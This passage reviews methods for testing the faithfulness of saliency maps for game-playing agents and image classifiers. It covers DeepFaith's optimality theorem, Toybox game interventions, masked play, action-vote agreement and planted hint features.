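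Two papers on image classifiers add tests other than the measures their methods optimize. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a method on deletion and insertion, averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred baselines, and uses other tests to show that its lead is not an artefact of the training objective. One of these tests, ROAD, is only partly independent because it also removes pixels and measures the effect on the output. Another compares the maps with the outlines of objects, which does not measure faithfulness. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, which optimizes the insertion and deletion areas directly, adds a test of how much the maps change when noise disturbs the network's layers. This test is more independent, although it can only reject a method.

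### Can one map satisfy every metric?

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers the best case for training on faithfulness metrics. If a single map were optimal on all of them, conflicts between metrics would be a sign that existing methods fall short, and optimizing for faithfulness scores would be right. The paper studies ten metrics, including deletion, insertion and several correlations, and applies its method to images, text and tables, but not to agents.

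Their argument starts with a map that gives feature j the score sⱼ. For any set of features I, let Δ(I) be the change in output when one hides the whole set. The theorem has three conditions:

1. All the metrics use the same measure of change Δ and the same measure of correlation.
2. A map exists whose summed scores have the highest possible correlation with Δ for every input and every collection of feature sets.
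3. The measure of how much of the prediction survives, which deletion and insertion use, always falls when Δ rises.

The second condition means that if set A has a total score at least as high as set B, hiding A must change the output at least as much as hiding B. The top i features have the highest total score of any i features, so hiding them changes the output the most at every step of the deletion curve. With the same replacement value, insertion is the reverse of hiding the least important features first, so the map is optimal for insertion too.

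Guo and colleagues present this as establishing that an optimal explanation exists, but its existence is one of the assumptions. The earlier example, in which an enemy and a gun together add 10 to the q-value and a shield adds 3, shows how easily that assumption fails. Hiding these sets lowers the q-value by the following amounts:

| Hidden features | Fall in the q-value |
|---|---|
| Gun | 10 |
| Shield | 3 |
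| Enemy and gun | 10 |
| Enemy and shield | 13 |

The first two rows require the gun to score higher than the shield. The enemy and gun together then score higher than the enemy and shield, so hiding the enemy and gun should do at least as much damage as hiding the enemy and shield. It does less, so no map can satisfy the condition.

The condition holds when each feature adds a fixed, non-negative amount to the output. In that case, hiding each feature once gives the ideal map, so training is unnecessary. Game-playing agents respond to combinations of features, such as the position of a ball relative to a paddle, so the condition will usually fail for them.

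Guo and colleagues train a network to approximate the ideal map. They generate maps with existing methods, discard near-duplicates, and remove any map that falls in the worst 13% to 22% on any of ten metrics. The network learns to imitate the remaining maps, then to maximize the correlation between features' summed scores and the effect of hiding them, which is almost exactly what several of the metrics measure. The final comparison uses the same ten metrics that were used to filter the training data.

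DeepFaith has the best average rank on all 12 tasks, tying with other methods on two, but the results on individual metrics point less clearly to a single best method. On retinal scans with the DeiT network, it comes first on only one of the ten metrics, insertion, and tenth of 15 methods on another. Seven methods share the ten first places. The average rank also counts some evidence more than once, because deletion and two other metrics put all 15 methods in exactly the same order. Counting those three as one changes DeepFaith's average rank from 3.4 to 3.75 and Kernel SHAP's from 4.2 to 5.0, so DeepFaith stays ahead.

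These results support the more modest claim that training can produce maps that do fairly well on many metrics at once. One of the 12 tasks is hard to check because the detailed scores for ImageNet photographs with DeiT are the same as those for retinal scans with another network, although the summary gives the two tasks different average ranks. The experiments also do not meet the theorem's first condition, since one metric uses a different measure of change and a different correlation from the others.

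A map that was optimal on all ten metrics would not necessarily be faithful. All ten are computed by hiding features and measuring the output, so off-distribution inputs could distort them all in the same way, and their agreement would add little evidence of faithfulness. The map would also explain only the output that was measured. It would still be useful, because it would correctly order the effects of hiding any two sets of features with the same replacement the metrics use.

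### Newer benchmarks for agents

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which avoids replacement values. It scores text explanations of agents that play Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model reads the explanation and predicts what the agent will do in a state the explanation did not cover. The score is the share of correct predictions.

SHAP is one of the tools available for writing these explanations, so the benchmark tests saliency only indirectly, and its scores can't rank saliency maps. The equivalent of a random-map control would be the language model's accuracy without any explanation, since the model may already predict that a thirsty player will look for water. The explanations are meant to reveal a particular agent's preferences instead of such general knowledge. But an explanation can lead to correct predictions through a feature that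 only correlates with the one the agent uses, as the distance on the sign does for the vehicle at the junction.

Maier and colleagues address the missing ground truth differently, by rebuilding the Atari 2600 console as a differentiable program. It reproduces the screen and memory exactly on all 64 games they tested. Because they know how every part of the program works, they can check whether a gradient map correctly traces a pixel back to the joystick or a byte of memory. So far they have done this only in a small qualitative study that does not rank methods. The check also covers only the console, so a method that passes it could still fail on an agent's network.

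## Checking saliency claims by changing the game or letting the agent play

Researchers can also test saliency maps by changing the game, letting the agent play while it sees only the marked pixels, predicting its actions from the maps, or training an agent to depend on a feature they chose. Unlike tests that blank pixels in single frames and track the agent's output, these checks avoid some of the choices that reverse rankings on insertion and deletion, but several test something other than a map's faithfulness.

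### Turning a claim into an experiment

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps of agents as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 had further experimental support. One was supported by running more games and the other two by changing the picture. For example, when a pellet was added next to a route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to have memorized, the agent went past without eating it. The claim by Greydanus and colleagues that their Pong agent hardly looked at the ball is among the 43 that nobody had tested.

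Some of the claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose stating each claim in the form "a set of features X is salient, so the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B". Researchers can then change X in the game and see whether the saliency changes as predicted.

They made the changes in Toybox, a version of several Atari games whose state researchers can edit, for example by moving an enemy. The game then draws the new frame itself, so the frame has no grey squares or specks of noise. It may still be unfamiliar to the agent if ordinary play never produces that state. They tested agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used three kinds of saliency map: the gradient, Noise Sensitivity, and object saliency, which hides one whole object at a time.

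### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Good Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above them. Saliency maps can highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent is aiming at it. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks, the saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. They conclude that the saliency depends heavily on location. They present this result only as plots and did not record where the agent sent the ball, so it is better evidence about the map than about the agent's aim.

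In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One explanation is that the agent used the score to track its position on a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and averaged 50 runs of 1,000 time steps for each change. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

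| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Noise Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The paper describes all but one of the object-saliency correlations as insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values assume that the 1,000 steps are independent. If the steps were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, only the correlation of 0.274 would be significant at the 5% level. Even that correlation is weak, and some of it may arise because Atrey and colleagues set saliency to zero and kept the last reward for the rest of the run when the agent died early.

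The maps marked the score, and changing the score hurt the agent, so the maps were probably right that the score mattered. But they could not show how the agent used it. Suppose an agent has memorized a route and turns left when the score is 50 and right when it is 60. Hiding the score disrupts both turns equally, so the score is equally salient at both. Changing a 50 to a 60 leaves the saliency the same but sends the agent the wrong way.

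The third case tested the idea that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer or further away. A negative correlation means closer enemies were more salient.

| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemies moved | Noise Sensitivity, ordinary play | Noise Sensitivity, enemies moved |
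|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(For enemy 2, the paper prints −0.298 in the first column, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030, so the extra size is probably a misprint.)

With object saliency, only enemy 4 clearly showed the expected correlation between saliency and distance. With Noise Sensitivity, all five enemies showed it in ordinary play, although the paper reports no correlation for that method. Moving the enemies eliminated the correlation for four of them and weakened it for the other. Something that tends to vary with distance in ordinary play, such as the part of the maze, may explain most of the pattern. Someone who had only watched the agent play with Noise Sensitivity maps would have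 had good reason to believe the wrong explanation.

### What a changed game can settle

These cases test what people infer from saliency maps and don't rank the three methods. A map can correctly show which pixels affect the agent's output even when the strategy people infer from it is wrong. Beylier and colleagues added their recolouring test for the same reason, since the share of saliency that falls on a feature can't establish that the agent uses it.

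Changing the game is still useful when metrics conflict, provided the saliency methods make different predictions. Suppose one map ranks an enemy as most important, another ranks the displayed score as most important, and the insertion and deletion metrics favor different maps. A researcher can move the enemy, change the score, and count how often each change alters the agent's action. If moving the enemy alters the action on 40% of frames and changing the score alters it on 2%, the first map is the better guide to the agent's choices in that situation. The size of each change matters, because moving an enemy by one pixel is a much weaker test than moving it across the maze. Because the test changes whole objects, it can't distinguish between two methods that mark different parts of the same enemy.

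### Playing with only the marked pixels

In masked play, the agent plays the game while seeing only the pixels that a saliency method marks, and researchers record its total reward instead of its output on one frame. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this test to compare four methods in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*.

Their own method uses the fact that different actions can earn the same reward. For example, a car may avoid the same collision whether it steers left by 0.12 or by 0.15. As with VisionMask, they train a network to produce a mask for each frame. The training objective favours masks on which the agent's action earns the same reward as its action on the full frame, and it penalizes large masks. The action-matching method in the comparison instead trains a mask to preserve the action. The table gives the average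 return over five random seeds.

| Game | Reward matching | Action matching | Noise Sensitivity | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

In every game, the agent earns about twice as much with Noise Sensitivity's maps as with the gradient's, and more still with those of either trained method. But the trained methods have the same advantage as VisionMask, because their training closely matches the test. Noise Sensitivity is not trained this way, and Zuo and colleagues point out that laying its map over the frame does not necessarily preserve the combination of features that leads to the agent's action.

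The comparison also doesn't hold the visible area constant. When Yang and colleagues removed the penalty on large masks, their network marked almost the whole screen, which is the same loophole as in Fake-CAM. The scale of the map also affects the result, as it does for VisionMask's accuracy metric. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a fairer design in which researchers perturb a fixed number of pixels and compare the loss in performance. Masked play also needs a random mask of the same area and the return on unmasked frames, and Yang and colleagues' comparison includes neither.

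They also don't report the spread between seeds. If the standard deviation were 20% of the mean, the difference between two averages of five would have a standard error of about 13%. The 204-point gap between the trained methods in Seaquest would be well under one standard error, while Noise Sensitivity's 731-point deficit would be more than two.

The main advantage of masked play is that it includes delayed effects. If a mask hides an approaching enemy and the agent dies 50 frames later, the return falls, even though the q-value on the first frame might barely have changed. But this also makes the cause of a low return harder to find. If a mask preserves the agent's action on 99% of frames, the chance that no action changes in 100 frames is about 37%. At 98%, it is only 13%. After the first changed action, the agent may reach states it would never normally see, and the mask already makes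 every frame unfamiliar. Two maps of almost equal quality can therefore produce very different returns, and maps of different quality can produce similar returns if the changed actions don't affect the game.

### An action that matters and a reward that doesn't

Yang and colleagues also removed lane markings in Duckietown, a driving simulator, and let the agent drive. Over 100 random seeds, the agent's return barely changed without the middle yellow line, fell slightly without the left white line, and fell sharply without the right white line. The action-matching maps marked all three lines. The reward-matching maps usually marked only the right white line, which agrees better with the driving results.

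They conclude that the saliency on the yellow line is redundant, which is right for the return. But the action-matching masks reproduced the agent's actions less closely without the yellow line and more closely with two extra yellow lines. The yellow line may therefore affect exactly how the agent steers without affecting how well it drives. Beechey and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining behaviour from explaining outcomes, and each map may be right for what it explains.

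The paper's second argument is weaker. Yang and colleagues trained another agent on roads with no yellow line and found that the action-matching map still marked the line when one was present. They treat this as proof that the map is wrong, because the agent had never learned to use the line. But a network can react to an object that was absent from its training, perhaps because a yellow line looks much like a white one. To test this, they would need to add and remove the line and check whether that agent's actions changed.

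Reward matching is a problem when rewards are rare. In Space Invaders, only 3.6% of steps bring a reward, and on most of the other steps almost any action would also earn zero and so count as a match. Yang and colleagues offer a version that matches rewards over several steps, which should help, but their comparison of returns uses the one-step version.

### Predicting the action from the map

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judge a method by whether its scores are enough to predict the agent's move. They compute each feature's importance for every action and let the feature vote for the action to which it contributes most. The predicted action is the one with the most votes. The agreement score is the share of the N frames on which the prediction is correct:

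L = (1/N) Σₛ 1[vote(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)]

where the term in brackets counts as 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't.

Features close to the agent count for more in the vote. One version ignores features beyond a cut-off distance, and the other gives each feature a weight that shrinks rapidly with distance. Suppose two nearby dots in Pac-Man vote west, one votes north, and four distant dots vote east. The vote predicts west with a short cut-off and east without one. In support of this choice, Chen and colleagues show that hiding distant features seldom changed their Pac-Man agent's action. Favoring nearby features is still an assumption about the agent. For each method, they report the cut-off that gave the highest agreement.

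Each cell gives the agreement for the weighted vote and then for the cut-off vote.

| Game | Occlusion Sensitivity | SARFA | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid of positions | 0.68, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.52 | 0.27, 0.28 | 0.27, 0.28 | 0.29, 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, image | 0.32, 0.40 | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.18, 0.38 | 0.15, 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, image | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.27, 0.35 | 0.29, 0.38 | 0.33, 0.29 | 0.21, 0.27 |
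| Breakout, image | 0.33, 0.46 | 0.23, 0.34 | 0.28, 0.44 | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.27, 0.38 |

Occlusion Sensitivity is far ahead of the gradient methods in the first row, where the input is a grid recording what is in each square. With four actions available to the agent, the gradient methods do little better than guessing. Setting a square to zero in this grid means the object is absent, which is the kind of change Occlusion Sensitivity handles well. Its lead shrinks with images, and in Space Invaders a gradient method comes first on both votes. The results therefore support Occlusion Sensitivity on that grid but are much weaker evidence for perturbation methods in general.

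One advantage of agreement over insertion and deletion is that it scores a map without hiding any pixels, so Occlusion Sensitivity can't win just because the metric uses the same replacement colour, as it can in the Atari benchmark. But the vote discards the size of each score, so the metric doesn't test the heat map users would see. A method can also score well because it captures how the game works, even if its map isn't faithful to the network. For example, a rule that lets every dot vote for the direction in which it lies might predict many of Pac-Man's moves without using any information from the network. That rule would be a useful control, as would always predicting the agent's most common action.

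### Features planted in advance

Planting a feature in the input comes closest to providing a right answer to check saliency maps against. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three games. The brightness of these pixels showed which action an expert agent would take. They trained one set of agents to copy the expert with these hints and a control set with random hints. Both sets played at least as well as humans, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. The Noise Sensitivity maps showed a clear difference between the two sets in all three games.

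The control agents make this a better test than the hints alone would. A method that marked the top of every frame because it is bright would mark the hints for both sets of agents, which would be wrong for the control agents. But Greydanus and colleagues tested only their own method and judged the maps by eye, so the experiment shows that Noise Sensitivity can find an obvious shortcut, not that it does so better than other methods.

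They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. With video alone, 35.5% chose the control agent, and 58.1% did after seeing the saliency maps.

People did much worse when they had to identify an agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four different rewards: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 participants explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. With SARFA maps, 22.5% of the answers were correct, against 25% for guessing. With videos of what the agent had done in similar situations during training, 53.0% were correct. Participants felt confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about SARFA maps, and about 24% of those were right.

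The result from Towers and colleagues shows that a good faithfulness score would be a poor reason to expect people to recognize an agent's goal from saliency maps. SARFA may still be faithful, because it explains the next action, and an agent may make the same move for several different goals. Towers and colleagues tested no other saliency method.

Recent work on image classifiers varies how much the network relies on a planted feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set. As the share rose, the classifier increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the attribution fell on the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut at rates from 0% to 100% and compares the classifier's accuracy with and without the shortcut. It then checks whether attributions to real image content fall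 as the classifier relies more on the shortcut.

The same design could be used with agents. One could train several agents with hints that are correct 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, then scramble the hints and count how often each agent changes its action. Suppose the agents change their actions on 2%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% of frames, respectively. A method that puts 3%, 8%, 30%, 60% and 85% of its saliency on the hints tracks how much the agents use them, while a method that puts 40% there for every agent does not. Scoring several methods this way would give a ranking that doesn't depend on a replacement value. The ranking would apply most directly to features like the hints, which are bright and never move, so a method that finds them could still miss a small moving ball.
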